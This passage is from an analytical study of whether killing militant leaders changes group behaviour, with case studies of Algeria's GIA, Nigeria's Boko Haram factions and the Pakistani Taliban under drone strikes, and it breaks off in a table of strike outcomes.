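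Islamic State leaders are still being killed in Iraq and Syria, the group's old heartland. On 19 June 2026 an American strike killed Ali Husayn al-Ulaywi, a senior member, in north-western Syria. ABC News' *Senior Islamic State leader killed by US airstrike in northwest Syria* (2026) reports that Syrian activists at first knew only that a missile had hit someone on a motorcycle. In November Iraq's security service announced the death of a Diyala province commander known as Khattab Jazira. According to Xinhua's *Senior IS leader killed in E. Iraq* (2026), the service accused him of killing citizens who had cooperated with the authorities.

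Some of the conditions of 2011 to 2013 have returned. American forces closed their last bases in Syria in April 2026. Sampson (2026) cites a US inspector general's finding that around 150 Islamic State detainees escaped as front lines shifted early in the year, and that up to 20,000 people left al-Hol, the camp that housed the families of fighters, unmonitored. The US military moved more than 5,000 other detainees to prisons in Iraq, where Baghdadi's men carried out their jailbreaks in 2012 and 2013.

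## The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria, 1992 to 1998

In 2005 Atiyah warned Zarqawi about alienating Sunnis and pointed to Algeria, where he had watched a jihadist movement ruin itself by turning on the public. The movement's most violent part was the Armed Islamic Group, known by its French initials, GIA. The group had seven leaders in under four years, and its targets widened from policemen to whole villages. Only one of the successions clearly changed the group's course, and insiders decided that one by a coup. The GIA is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that removing leaders makes a group worse.

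Algeria ended one-party rule in 1989. The Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), a new party that called for an Islamic state, won 188 of parliament's 430 seats in the first round of an election in December 1991 and was heading for a large majority in the second. In January 1992 the generals forced the president to resign and cancelled the election. They banned the FIS, and a military court sentenced its two main leaders, Abassi Madani and Ali Belhadj, to twelve years in prison. The army also interned thousands of ordinary party members in the Sahara. *Islamism, Violence and Reform in Algeria* (International Crisis Group, 2004) attributes much of the scale of the war that followed to these internments, because they made outlaws of the party members and drove them towards armed groups that might otherwise have stayed marginal.

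The GIA's founders had never wanted the election. Many had volunteered for the war against the Soviets in Afghanistan, and they regarded democracy as heresy. In August 1993 the group denied that the coup had prompted its revolt, which it claimed to have been preparing for years. Hafez (2017), in *Fratricidal Rebels*, nonetheless says such militants benefited most from the coup. They could not compete with established FIS leaders in elections, and the army had now imprisoned most of those leaders or driven them abroad. The GIA may therefore have gained most from the removal of its political rivals.

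### Seven leaders

The security forces began arresting and killing the group's organizers before it had fully formed. In July 1992 they arrested Mansour Meliani, who had first used the group's name for a band of Afghan veterans. In September they attacked a unity meeting at Tamesguida, south-west of Algiers, and killed Mohamed Allal, who led another network. The two networks merged in October, but the police arrested the leader they had chosen almost at once, so Allal's deputy, a panel beater named Abdelhak Layada, took over.

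The early dates in the table come mainly from *What Is the GIA?* by Izel, Wafa and Isaac (1999). They give the fullest chronology, although they wrote it to support their argument that the GIA was an army front from September 1994.

| Leader | In post | How he lost the post | New targets in his time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdelhak Layada | October 1992 to mid-1993 | Arrest | Officials, journalists, intellectuals |
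| Aissa Ben Ammar | July to August 1993 | Killed | None recorded |
| Djafar al-Afghani | August 1993 to February 1994 | Killed | Foreigners |
| Cherif Gousmi | March to September 1994 | Killed | The French embassy |
| Mahfoud Tadjine | Autumn 1994 | Coup by Zitouni | None recorded |
| Djamel Zitouni | October 1994 to July 1996 | Killed, probably by former members | Rival Islamists, dissenting members, crowds in Algeria and France |
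| Antar Zouabri | July 1996 to February 2002 | Killed by security forces | Villagers, in large massacres |

According to Hafez, the regime had killed or captured three national leaders in a row by 1995. Including Ben Ammar, who was leader for only weeks, makes four.

The GIA began killing foreigners soon after al-Afghani took over. In September 1993 it abducted and murdered two Frenchmen, and by the end of December another 24 foreigners had been killed. International Crisis Group puts the total at more than 100 by 1997. According to *Eurojihad* (2014), a study of jihadist terrorism in Europe, 42 French expatriates died between 1993 and 1996. Izel and colleagues note that the campaign began a week after the FIS opened its first foreign office, in Germany, which suggests that rivalry with the party was already influencing the GIA's choices.

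Gousmi was not clearly more hardline than the emir before him. In May 1994 he persuaded several other armed groups to join the GIA, as well as two prominent FIS figures, Mohamed Said and Abderrezak Redjam. Some of his own men distrusted the newcomers. Gousmi argued that a respected preacher like Said would widen the group's popular support, and he won his men over by insisting that the newcomers join as individuals and renounce elections. He was still no moderate. That August the GIA attacked the French embassy and proclaimed a caliphate, and one of the commanders who had joined in May left in protest at its conduct.

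Security forces killed Gousmi on 26 September 1994. The group's consultative council endorsed his deputy, Tadjine, but Zitouni ousted Tadjine with the help of Zouabri and others. Zitouni was about 30, the son of a poultry merchant, and had little religious education. In December his men hijacked an Air France airliner in Algiers, apparently intending to crash it in Paris, and French commandos stormed it in Marseille. Bombings in Algerian cities followed in January 1995. That summer and autumn, a bombing campaign in France killed seven people and injured more than 100, according to the Washington Institute.

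Lia and Kjøk (2001), in *Islamist Insurgencies, Diasporic Support Networks, and Their Host States*, doubt that fanaticism explains the GIA's attacks on France. French police had already made the country less useful as a refuge and source of funds, the war in Algeria had reached a critical stage, and the GIA thought it could frighten Paris into ending its support for the Algerian government. After 1995, while Zitouni was still emir, the group again showed restraint in Europe. Much of this evidence came from the police through the press, and Lia and Kjøk warn that the police were sometimes biased. In 2000 a French judge found that officers had fabricated evidence that an Algerian activist belonged to the GIA.

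### The massacres of 1997

In November 1995 Algerians voted in a presidential election despite the GIA's death threats. Official turnout was 75 per cent, though that figure may be inflated. Zitouni concluded that society as a whole had abandoned Islam. Earlier emirs had punished women who went unveiled and newsagents who sold the national papers, but the new doctrine made almost anyone outside the group a legitimate target.

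Zitouni died in July 1996, and Zouabri took over two days later. The first village massacres came that autumn around Medea, south of Algiers, and the victims seem to have been Islamist families who opposed the GIA's leaders. Hafez cites a list of at least 76 massacres between November 1996 and July 2001, 42 of them in 1997. Most took place in a belt of villages around and west of the capital, where the GIA was active.

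Nobody knows how many people died. International Crisis Group reports many hundreds of deaths in the two worst waves of killing, from July to September 1997 and around the following New Year, while the Washington Institute puts the toll for 1996 and 1997 in the thousands. At Bentalha, on the edge of Algiers, the authorities first announced 85 deaths on the night of 22 September 1997, but other counts range from about 200 to 400. Estimates for the whole war range from 100,000 to 200,000 dead, with another 6,000 to 18,000 missing.

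Responsibility is also uncertain. The GIA claimed massacres in January, March and June 1997, but many others have no reliable claim, and the government kept independent investigators away. Jacob Mundy's *Imaginative Geographies of Algerian Violence* criticizes accounts that attribute the killing to the killers' Islamism. He contends that the violence came to be labelled Islamic for reasons that had little to do with the participants' motives.

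### Purges and rivals

Hafez explains the GIA's violence mainly by its rivalry with a more moderate armed group. In July 1994 FIS loyalists who had refused Gousmi's merger formed the Islamic Salvation Army (AIS). It fought to get the party legalized again and limited its attacks to the security forces and officials connected with the coup. Hafez argues that such a rival threatens an extremist group because it belongs to the same movement, so fighters and supporters can switch to it without feeling that they have betrayed the cause. The rival's success would also exclude the extremists, because a deal that brought the FIS back into politics would have no place for the GIA. He argues that extremists respond to such threats by killing their rivals, whereas more centrist groups form alliances or make terms.

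The order of events fits Hafez's argument fairly well. The GIA's extreme aims came before its war on other Islamists, so the infighting cannot have caused them. In the spring of 1995 the AIS published letters condemning violence against women, children and the old. On 4 May the GIA gave AIS leaders a month to repent and join. It then shot a founder of the FIS in a Paris mosque, and in January 1996 it declared war on the AIS. He also tests two other explanations. If infighting were about resources, it should have centred on Algeria's oil and gas fields, but these were far to the south and well guarded. If it were about one group overpowering another, the two should have been unequal in size, but estimates for 1994 and 1995 give the GIA 2,000 to 5,000 fighters and the AIS 4,000 to 8,000.

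The AIS competed by advertising its restraint, so this was not outbidding in the usual sense. It also stopped fighting on 1 October 1997, after secret talks with the army, yet some of the worst massacres came three months later.

Most of Zitouni's Islamist victims may have been members of his own group. Clashes between the GIA and the AIS killed about 60 militants in 1995. An Algerian journalist told International Crisis Group that Zitouni had Said and some 500 supporters executed in the purge that became public that November. One of the group's founders later recalled that nobody dared to disagree openly, and a former commander said that fighters had died for listening to cassettes of the imprisoned FIS leaders. The purge was partly a power struggle. Said's faction had tried to take over the GIA, or at least moderate it, in the autumn of 1994. The day before his execution, another commander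 said in a filmed confession that Said had plotted with Tadjine to overthrow Zitouni. A confession under those conditions is poor evidence, but Zitouni had taken the post by force and had reason to fear losing it the same way.

The purge also drove out people who might have restrained the leadership. Mustapha Kertali, who commanded the Larbaa district near Algiers, broke away after refusing an order to attack the families of policemen. That order came from the top, so it cannot be explained by leaders losing control of their subordinates. By early 1996 dozens of units had left the group.

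Kalyvas (1999), in *Wanton and Senseless?*, had already rejected extremist ideology as the explanation for the massacres. He treats them as a rational strategy for keeping civilian support under difficult constraints, using terror to deter villagers from siding with the government. Many had done so, since the government had armed some 150,000 militiamen by 1997. Many of the known victims were also chosen deliberately. At Ktiten the killers went after the extended family of Ali Benhadjar, a commander who had defected, and at Bentalha they went after relatives of AIS fighters. Hafez too describes the massacres as punishment for changing sides, so the two accounts disagree more about whether ideology mattered than about the killers' purpose. Kalyvas's argument explains the timing better, but it does less to explain why the AIS, which was also losing ground to the government, did not massacre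 villagers.

The selection of harder men under state pressure therefore explains part of the GIA's radicalization. Layada, who left prison in 2006, blamed the killing of civilians on his successors, although under him the group had issued religious rulings for the murder of journalists and intellectuals. The killing of Gousmi mattered more, because it opened a contest between people who wanted to use the GIA to bargain and people who rejected any settlement. Tadjine had the council's backing and might have kept the coalition together. But the state did not choose Zitouni, and Zitouni's purges probably did more than any killing by the security forces to ensure that the next emir would be no milder. That emir, Zouabri, had helped carry out the 1994 coup. Hafez says it is hard to separate leaders' personal qualities from ideology in this case.

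### The claim that the army steered the group

Many Algerians believed that military intelligence was behind the GIA. Izel and colleagues argue that from September 1994 the GIA was a counter-guerrilla force, an armed group that poses as insurgents to discredit and destroy the real ones. The Rhodesian army had such a force in the 1970s, the Selous Scouts, which persuaded captured guerrillas to change sides and infiltrate their former comrades.

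There is good evidence for part of the claim. A former defence minister, Khaled Nezzar, has publicly acknowledged that the intelligence services infiltrated the rebellion, and a former intelligence officer, Mohamed Samraoui, has described his own part in it. Many of the units that left the GIA in 1995 and 1996 accused the services of taking it over. International Crisis Group concludes that manipulation of the GIA was arguably the main reason the rebels never united. It also cites evidence that the military knew of massacres as they happened and chose not to intervene.

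Infiltrating a group is different from commanding it, however. Former officers have produced few documents to support their accounts. The FIS and the breakaway units had strong reasons to disown the atrocities, and one man said to have been an agent close to Zitouni confessed under torture. International Crisis Group found no proof that the army itself carried out the massacres. The GIA was already killing journalists and foreigners well before September 1994. One of its former commanders, later a religious official in al-Qaeda's North African branch, blames the GIA's course on poor religious training and mutual mistrust.

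The leaders' time in post can support either side. No emir before Zitouni lasted a year, but he lasted 21 months and Zouabri more than five years. The army may have protected the men who were useful to it, or leaders who trusted nobody may have been harder to find. If the army installed Zitouni, the GIA's later course would be very weak evidence of what happens when a group is left to replace a dead leader.

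### The split of 1998

Hassan Hattab, who commanded the GIA east of Algiers, had refused to recognize Zitouni. Izel and colleagues date his break with Zouabri to September 1996, before the largest massacres. In September 1998 he founded the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC). Mapping Militants attributes the split to disagreement over attacking civilians. The massacres gave Hattab a reason to form a separate organization and a way to win over the GIA's remaining members, though they probably did not start the quarrel. A faction of Boko Haram in Nigeria later broke away on similar grounds.

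The GSPC kept fighting the state and aimed its attacks at soldiers and police. This restraint also won it allies. The GIA had lost its ties with al-Qaeda because it condemned Muslim society. According to the Washington Institute, al-Qaeda gave money and logistical help to the GSPC instead. An Algerian newspaper claimed that bin Laden had created the new group himself, but the Algerian authorities had an interest in exaggerating the connection. The GSPC also absorbed much of the GIA's network abroad. By about 2005 the GIA no longer existed.

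Hattab's own group removed him as leader in 2003 after he favoured reconciliation with the government. His successor, Nabil Sahraoui, pledged allegiance to bin Laden that October. In 2007 the GSPC became al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb, and that December its car bombs in Algiers killed dozens of people, including 17 United Nations staff.

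## Boko Haram after Mohammed Yusuf

Al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb (AQIM), which grew out of the GIA's 1998 split, later gave money and training to a militant movement in northern Nigeria that outsiders call Boko Haram. Police had shot and killed its leader, Mohammed Yusuf, in custody in July 2009. Under his deputy, Abubakar Shekau, the movement went from occasional raids on police stations to killing thousands of people a year. But Yusuf was already fighting the state when he died, and the security forces killed hundreds of his followers in the same week, so it is hard to say how much of this escalation his death caused. There is better evidence that Shekau himself shaped the violence. A faction that broke with him in 2016 generally spared Muslim civilians and still became the stronger fighting force.

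### Yusuf's movement

Yusuf preached in Maiduguri, the capital of Borno State in Nigeria's poor and mostly Muslim north-east. He taught that Western-style education (*boko* in Hausa) was *haram*, or forbidden, and the press named his group after this teaching. Members use a longer Arabic name, usually shortened to JAS. A former member told HumAngle, a Nigerian news outlet, that only 40 or 50 people followed Yusuf when he left his old mosque in 2002 or 2003, and that about two years later his new mosque was too small for the crowd. Much of his appeal was political. He preached against corrupt officials, and *Leadership Targeting as a Counterterrorism Strategy* (Animasawun) describes a sermon at which unemployed graduates tore up their certificates.

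Yusuf wanted an Islamic state but disagreed with more impatient colleagues about when to fight for it. Hudson Institute's *The Origins of Boko Haram and Why It Matters* reconstructs the dispute from interviews and the movement's documents. In 2003 a rival leader, Muhammad Ali, argued that Muslims could not live under Nigeria's government and that the time for jihad had come. Yusuf replied that they could live under it if they publicly rejected its laws, and that the movement needed more time to preach, recruit and obtain weapons. Ali's followers set up a commune near the border with Niger and raided police posts that December. Soldiers destroyed the commune on 1 January 2004, and Ali died soon afterwards.

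Yusuf, who had gone to Saudi Arabia, denied any part in the raids, and the authorities let him come home. He told interviewers that he wanted an Islamic system "through dialogue". In September 2004 another faction left him because it thought he had become too moderate, though he won it back the next year. He restrained men who wanted to fight sooner, but his argument with Ali suggests that he was asking them to wait until they were ready.

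### The uprising of July 2009

The final confrontation began with a dispute about motorcycle helmets. On 11 June 2009 a joint police and army unit clashed with a funeral procession whose members refused to wear them, and the unit opened fire. Human Rights Watch's *Spiraling Violence* (2012) reports 17 people injured, while Animasawun reports 17 killed. Yusuf demanded justice, but the authorities neither investigated nor apologized. In late July police found bomb-making materials in the house of one of the movement's members, and another member blew himself up while making a bomb. According to HumAngle's *How A Series Of Blunders Paved The Way For Boko Haram Insurgency*, a senior member named Mamman Nur preached that the movement was cornered.

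On 26 July members burned a police station in Bauchi city. Security forces killed dozens of them in response, and Yusuf swore revenge. That night his followers, armed with bows, knives and guns, attacked police stations, officers' homes, churches and the main prison in Maiduguri. By morning they held large parts of the city. The army brought in tanks and shelled Yusuf's compound. More than 800 people died in five days across four states, and both sides executed captives.

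Soldiers caught Yusuf on 30 July and handed him to the police. Two witnesses told Human Rights Watch they saw officers shoot him inside the police headquarters, and one said Yusuf was in handcuffs. Police officials claimed he had died in a gun battle, but journalists had already photographed his handcuffed body, and the colonel whose men had captured him said there had been no shootout. The information minister called the death "the best thing that could have happened to Nigeria". Officials also wrongly announced that they had killed Shekau.

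### Shekau's war

Shekau announced in a video in June 2010 that he had taken over and promised revenge, though he had already been acting as leader for months. *Demystifying al-Qaida in Nigeria* (Zenn, 2017) uses letters that US forces found in Osama bin Laden's house to show that Shekau sent three men to an AQIM commander in August 2009. The group was short of weapons and money, and wanted training for its fighters in batches of 200. AQIM's leader agreed and ordered a payment of $250,000. In September 2010 Shekau's men attacked Bauchi prison and freed about 150 members whom the state had held since the uprising.

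Under Shekau the movement's methods changed a great deal, but its aims hardly did. Yusuf had wanted Islamic law to replace Nigeria's constitution, and Shekau's spokesmen demanded the same. At first Shekau's men killed officials and hostile clerics, but they went on to plunder villages and bomb markets, churches and any mosque they considered infidel. They adopted suicide bombing in 2011 and used it that August against the United Nations building in Abuja, killing 23 people. In April 2014 they abducted 276 schoolgirls from the town of Chibok. By then the movement was also seizing territory, and it later used girls as suicide bombers.

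| Period | Deaths | Who did the killing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2009 | More than 800 | Boko Haram and the security forces | Human Rights Watch |
| July 2009 to September 2012 | At least 1,500 | Suspected Boko Haram members | Human Rights Watch |
| 2014 | 6,600 | Boko Haram | Hudson Institute |
| 2009 to 2019 | About 18,000 | Boko Haram, including its factions | Hudson Institute |

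These figures do not make a proper yearly series, and they begin with the uprising, so they can't be compared directly with Yusuf's years as leader. Zenn describes 2004 to 2009 as a period of few attacks. Human Rights Watch took its numbers from press reports and warns that criminal gangs may have committed some crimes under Boko Haram's name. Such errors can't explain the size of the rise, from an average of about 470 killings a year up to September 2012 to 14 times as many in 2014. The rise was gradual at first, and Boko Haram killed more people in the first half of 2012 than in 2010 and 2011 together.

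### Did the killing radicalize the movement?

Animasawun compares Boko Haram's attacks before and after Yusuf's death and calls the killing "a medicine worse than the ailment". A security officer he interviewed, who had known both Yusuf and his successor, Shekau, remembered Yusuf as an amiable man who came to him with complaints and asked permission for rallies. The officer said Shekau would not even exchange greetings. Other interviewees said that most people who joined under Yusuf were not killers.

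Counting attacks before and after Yusuf's death cannot show what would have happened if he had lived. Animasawun's own interviews also make the early movement look less harmless, since they describe underground bunkers and armed robberies that members called "God's work". He reports that Yusuf's disciples twice tried and failed to assassinate Ja'far Adam, a cleric who had taught Yusuf and then turned against him. Gunmen killed Adam in 2007. Yusuf's son later denied that his father's followers were responsible, but the Council on Foreign Relations suggests the denial may be self-serving.

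The evidence for revenge is more direct. In September 2010 a member told the BBC's Hausa service that the group was on a "revenge mission" because the police had killed so many of its people. A defendant in a 2011 trial said that he and the others were avenging Yusuf. Shekau's men also circulated video of Yusuf's last hours to win sympathy. But the group's killings increased most steeply three to five years after Yusuf died, when the desire for revenge should have been fading. The state's conduct may help explain this. Human Rights Watch found that the security forces had killed hundreds of suspects and ordinary residents, burned homes and held people for years without trial. These abuses gave recruits a new grievance and made residents unwilling to inform on the group.

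Scholars disagree about how violent the movement was at first. Alexander Thurston and Marc-Antoine Pérouse de Montclos emphasize local causes such as poverty, politics and religious doctrine, and consider al-Qaeda's role marginal. Some writers who share their emphasis call the early movement peaceful, which makes the 2009 crackdown the turning point. Zenn argues that al-Qaeda helped to found the movement, that Yusuf announced a coming jihad in June 2009, and that the survivors could not have recovered as they did without AQIM's help. The Hudson Institute's researcher visited the site of the 2003 commune and took a position between them. Residents remembered about 70 people with machetes, bows and one pistol, and the researcher found no credible evidence of working links with al-Qaeda before 2009. Zenn infers such links from how quickly Shekau's envoys reached AQIM. But at least one of the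 envoys had fought alongside AQIM's predecessor, so personal contacts might be enough to explain this.

Despite their differences, Zenn and the Hudson Institute agree that Yusuf meant to fight eventually and that AQIM's help after July 2009 was substantial. An older Nigerian case suggests how much that help may have mattered. In December 1980 the army crushed an uprising by the Maitatsine sect in the city of Kano and killed its leader. More than 4,000 people died. Remnants of the sect fought the security forces for another five years, and hundreds more people died, but the mass killing and the leader's death were not enough to produce a successor like Shekau or an insurgency on Boko Haram's scale. The two movements differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

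Yusuf's death probably made the war harder to stop, since it gave the movement a martyr and removed someone with whom officials could still talk, but it did not start the war. Its effect cannot be separated from that of losing hundreds of other members, because the state removed them at the same time.

### The breaks with Shekau

Some of Shekau's commanders thought he killed too freely. According to Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024), a small network outside Borno left him in 2011 because he endorsed extreme violence against Muslim civilians. The Hudson Institute dates the break to 2012. The new group, Ansaru, won al-Qaeda's support, and Zenn identifies two of Ansaru's founders as men Shekau had sent to AQIM in 2009. *From Boko Haram to Ansaru* (Pantucci and Jesperson, 2015) notes that the group seemed to prefer kidnapping and killing Westerners. It stayed small, and the Hudson Institute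 knew of no attack that Ansaru had claimed after 2013.

The 2016 split was much larger. Shekau had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in March 2015, and his movement became its West Africa Province (ISWAP). In August 2016 the Islamic State named Mohammed Yusuf's son Habib, known as Abu Musab al-Barnawi, as the province's new governor. Accounts differ on whether the Islamic State deposed Shekau or merely recognized commanders who had already left him. Shekau refused to step down, kept a large following and went back to the name JAS.

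JAS and ISWAP disagreed above all about robbing Muslim civilians. Both distinguish goods captured in battle from goods taken from civilians. JAS regards Muslims who have not joined it as apostates, so it lets its fighters rob them. Its fighters also kidnap girls and force them into marriage. ISWAP forbids its fighters to steal from Muslim civilians or force captives into marriage. It taxes people instead and offers them its own courts and policing. ISWAP's leaders move fighters between units, keep a central arsenal and track members on computers, while JAS commanders keep their own weapons and most of their loot.

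ISWAP's restraint is limited, however. It considers the massacre and enslavement of non-Muslims legitimate, and it has massacred Muslims it accused of spying, refusing taxes or resisting its rule. Crisis Group nonetheless attributes part of ISWAP's early success to its better relations with Muslim civilians, which made it easier to collect taxes. Advice from the Islamic State also helped. ISWAP claimed an average of 26 attacks a month in 2020, 30 in 2021 and 38 in 2022, and in July 2022 it stormed a prison on the outskirts of Abuja.

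In early 2024, UN monitors estimated that ISWAP had 4,000 to 7,000 fighters and JAS had 1,500 to 2,000. Crisis Group is wary of these numbers because unnamed governments supplied them without explaining their methods. ISWAP's operations are better evidence of its strength. Daily Maverick's *Lake Chad Basin’s remote, vulnerable military bases in terror group’s crosshairs* (2025) counts at least 15 ISWAP attacks on military outposts in the first half of 2025. At Malam Fatori, near the border with Niger, its fighters killed at least 20 soldiers, including the battalion's commander, in three hours. They used drones to drop explosives, and defectors said the Islamic State had sent at least six trainers from the Middle East.

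### Shekau's death

ISWAP had its own leadership disputes. Its military chief, Mustapha Kirmima, forced al-Barnawi to step down in 2019. Al-Barnawi returned in 2021 with the Islamic State's backing, had Kirmima arrested, and ordered an attack on Shekau's base in the Sambisa forest. Nigerian air strikes had already hemmed in Shekau's men. According to Crisis Group's *Fighting among Boko Haram Splinters Rages On*, ISWAP advanced so easily that it seemed to have made a deal with some of his commanders. On 19 May 2021 its fighters cornered Shekau and offered him the chance to surrender, but he blew himself up.

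ISWAP then summoned the JAS leaders in Sambisa, told them to stop robbing Muslims, and began confiscating their guns. Many fighters depended on robbery for a living, so several thousand surrendered to Nigeria and Cameroon over the next two years. Others fought on from the islands of Lake Chad and the Mandara mountains. Shekau's reported choice of successor, a cleric named Sahalaba, favoured reconciliation with ISWAP. In March 2022 the main field commander, Bakura Doro, had Sahalaba killed and took his place.

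Shekau's death did not make JAS more moderate. The men who stayed preferred his rules to ISWAP's, and former fighters say that the freedom to rob makes JAS more attractive. Late in 2022 Bakura captured several of the lake's islands, including ISWAP's headquarters. An ISWAP commander named Kaila soon joined him, after ISWAP arrested one of Kaila's deputies, reportedly for using opioids, and refused to let Kaila's men keep all their loot. ISWAP claimed only 21 attacks in the first nine months of 2023, but 44 in December alone. Former members of both factions told Crisis Group that since 2021 the factions had lost more fighters to each other than to any army.

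### The two factions in 2026

The feud continues, though most of the recent casualty figures come from security sources and cannot be checked. allAfrica's *Nigeria* reports renewed fighting in February 2025 after an attempt to reconcile failed. In January 2026 ISWAP attacked JAS camps in the Mandara mountains, beginning about a week of clashes that killed scores, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *FG, U.S. strike arms deal as insurgents’ clash claims scores in Borno*. Naija News' *Scores Killed As Boko Haram, ISWAP Fighters Clash In Lake Chad* (2026) reports that in July JAS killed dozens of ISWAP fighters on the Lake Chad islands and seized two boats.

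ISWAP is under pressure but can still send fighters abroad. allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security Studies, cites defectors who say that ISWAP's council decided to send 100 fighters to help the Islamic State's Sahel branch in Mali. It also reports that strikes in May killed a commander and about 200 fighters, and that the group has raised its taxes and lowered its recruitment age to 15. HumAngle's *Ideology, Blood, and War* reports that al-Barnawi and a brother died in explosions of their own making.

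JAS kills far fewer people than it did at its peak between 2012 and 2015, and after Shekau's death it broke into several autonomous units that remained loyal to Bakura, according to the Hudson Institute. It gained some room to operate because the region's armies concentrated on ISWAP, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2025). It has also spread far from Borno. HSToday's *Northwest Nigeria's New Jihadist Front* describes a JAS faction, the Sadiku network, that moved in 2025 to a national park near the border with Benin, where it kidnaps people and attacks communities alongside groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.

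The Nigerian military is still trying to kill ISWAP's leaders. Oduah (2026), in *OPHK troops destroy ISWAP enclaves in Lake Chad, kill 16 terrorists*, reports that air and artillery strikes in October killed 16 suspected ISWAP fighters at three sites near Lake Chad where, according to intelligence, some of the group's senior men were located.

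## The Pakistani Taliban under drone strikes

American drones missed the leaders of militant groups in Pakistan about twice as often as they killed them. Researchers can therefore compare groups that lost a leader with groups whose leader escaped, which they cannot do for Iraq, Algeria or Nigeria. The most frequent target was the Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), or Pakistani Taliban, an alliance that has fought the Pakistani state since 2007 and is separate from the Afghan Taliban. It has had four leaders, and drones killed the first three. After the second was killed, an outsider took over and a wave of factions broke away, but violence in Pakistan fell while he was in charge. Since 2020 it has risen almost fivefold under the fourth leader, who has not been killed. The most careful statistical study of the drone campaign finds more attacks after a leader's death, but much of that increase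 seems to come from al-Qaeda's branches in other countries.

### The first two leaders, 2007 to 2013

Baitullah Mehsud founded the Pakistani Taliban (TTP) in December 2007 by uniting about thirteen armed groups from Pakistan's tribal areas, the semi-autonomous districts along the Afghan border. He came from the Mehsuds, a Pashtun tribe of South Waziristan that supplied many of the alliance's fighters. Local commanders kept control of their own fighters. The political scientist Paul Staniland classes the TTP as a "parochial" group, meaning that its local units are stronger than its centre.

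A drone killed Baitullah on 5 August 2009, after two earlier strikes missed him. The TTP's council took about three weeks to choose Hakimullah Mehsud, a young commander from the same tribe, over his rival Wali ur Rehman Mehsud. Rigterink notes that infighting among the leaders split the organization that year. In October the TTP raided the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. Later that month a car bomb killed more than 100 people in a Peshawar market, many of them women and children, and the TTP denied responsibility. The denial could mean that Hakimullah had lost control of some of his men, or only that the attack had embarrassed him. The army had invaded South Waziristan eleven days before the bombing, and attacks had been increasing since troops stormed the Red Mosque in Islamabad in July 2007.

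Drones targeted Hakimullah five times, and officials wrongly reported his death in early 2010. In May 2013 a strike killed Wali ur Rehman, by then his deputy, whom many Pakistanis considered more willing to negotiate than Hakimullah. The fifth strike on Hakimullah killed him on 1 November 2013, a day before a delegation was due to leave with the government's invitation to peace talks. Pakistan's interior minister accused the United States of murdering the peace effort. Rigterink reports that Hakimullah was said to be ready for talks, that the TTP argued after his death about whether civilians were legitimate targets, and that its attacks then spiked. Nobody knows whether the talks would have succeeded, but the 2013 strikes killed both the leader who might have signed a deal and his most likely moderate successor.

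### Fazlullah and the breakaways of 2014

Within a week the council chose Mullah Fazlullah, whose men had shot the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai in 2012. He came from the Swat valley, outside the tribal areas, and was hiding in Afghanistan. He was the first leader from outside the Mehsud tribe, and many Mehsud commanders had wanted Khan Said, a Mehsud also known as Sajna.

Three groups of commanders broke away from the TTP within a year. In May 2014 Khan Said left with much of the Mehsud wing, accusing the leadership of extortion, kidnapping and bombing public places. In August commanders led by Omar Khalid Khorasani, from the Mohmand district, formed Jamaat-ul-Ahrar. They had opposed the TTP's short-lived peace talks with the government that spring. In November they killed about 60 people with a bomb at the Wagah crossing on the Indian border. The third group, six commanders, swore allegiance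 in October to Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State's caliph. One of them, Hafiz Saeed Khan, became the first emir of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch in January 2015.

The factions left the TTP for different reasons. Khan Said complained that it was too brutal, while Jamaat-ul-Ahrar and the Islamic State's recruits wanted more war. The Mehsud split probably happened mostly because Fazlullah was absent and not a Mehsud. The Islamic State's recruits were also drawn to Baghdadi, who had just declared a caliphate and was winning battles. An army offensive that began in North Waziristan in June 2014 was scattering the commanders, which would have strained the alliance under any leader.

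On 16 December 2014 TTP gunmen killed about 150 people at an army-run school in Peshawar, more than 130 of them pupils. The group claimed responsibility and called the massacre revenge for the offensive. Its leaders defended the attack, which suggests that they chose this violence rather than lost control of their fighters. Pakistan resumed executions and continued the offensive, and the TTP lost most of its remaining territory.

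### Noor Wali Mehsud and the reunion

A US drone killed Fazlullah in Afghanistan's Kunar province in June 2018. His successor was Noor Wali Mehsud, a cleric and former judge in the group's courts. Mehsud soon issued rules that limited attacks to the security forces and certain other enemies and banned bombings in public places. Khan Said's wing had already rejoined the group in 2017. Jamaat-ul-Ahrar and one of its offshoots rejoined in August 2020, and other small factions followed.

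The Afghan Taliban's victory in August 2021 gave the TTP a safer refuge and freed hundreds of its prisoners, including Faqir Muhammad, a senior commander whom a drone had missed. Noor Wali's authority still has limits. After a ceasefire collapsed, a bomber killed more than 80 people, nearly all of them police, in a Peshawar mosque in January 2023. A Jamaat-ul-Ahrar commander claimed the attack, but the TTP's spokesman denied it. Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a commander in North Waziristan who survived two drone strikes, still runs a separate and very active group.

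The Pak Institute for Peace Studies, a research organization in Islamabad, counts attacks by all militants in Pakistan, including Baloch separatists, in its yearly *Pakistan Security Report*.

| Year | TTP leader | Attacks in Pakistan | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Baitullah, then Hakimullah | 2,586 | 3,021 |
| 2013 | Hakimullah, then Fazlullah | 1,717 | 2,451 |
| 2014 | Fazlullah | 1,206 | 1,723 |
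| 2015 | Fazlullah | 625 | 1,069 |
| 2018 | Fazlullah, then Noor Wali | 262 | 595 |
| 2020 | Noor Wali | 146 | 220 |
| 2022 | Noor Wali | 262 | 419 |
| 2024 | Noor Wali | 521 | 852 |
| 2025 | Noor Wali | 699 | 1,034 |

The TTP accounts for much of the recent rise. The Global Terrorism Index, an annual ranking, attributes 482 attacks and 558 deaths to it in 2024. But the national totals have not risen and fallen with the removals of TTP leaders. They halved in the year after the school massacre, when the TTP was divided and had its most notorious leader. They began rising again in 2021, three years after the last removal, as the group reunited and its Afghan hosts took power. Pakistan apparently tried to kill Noor Wali with an air strike on Kabul in October 2025, but he appeared in a recording soon afterwards and was still in charge at the start of 2026.

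### Strikes that hit and strikes that missed

Rigterink tried to isolate the effect of a leader's death. She coded reports on 443 drone strikes between 2004 and 2015 and matched them to the monthly attacks of thirteen groups. The strikes aimed at killing a recognised leader hit only five of those groups.

| Group | Strikes that missed a leader | Strikes that killed a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani Taliban | 13 | 4 |
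| Al-Qaeda | 8 | 6 |
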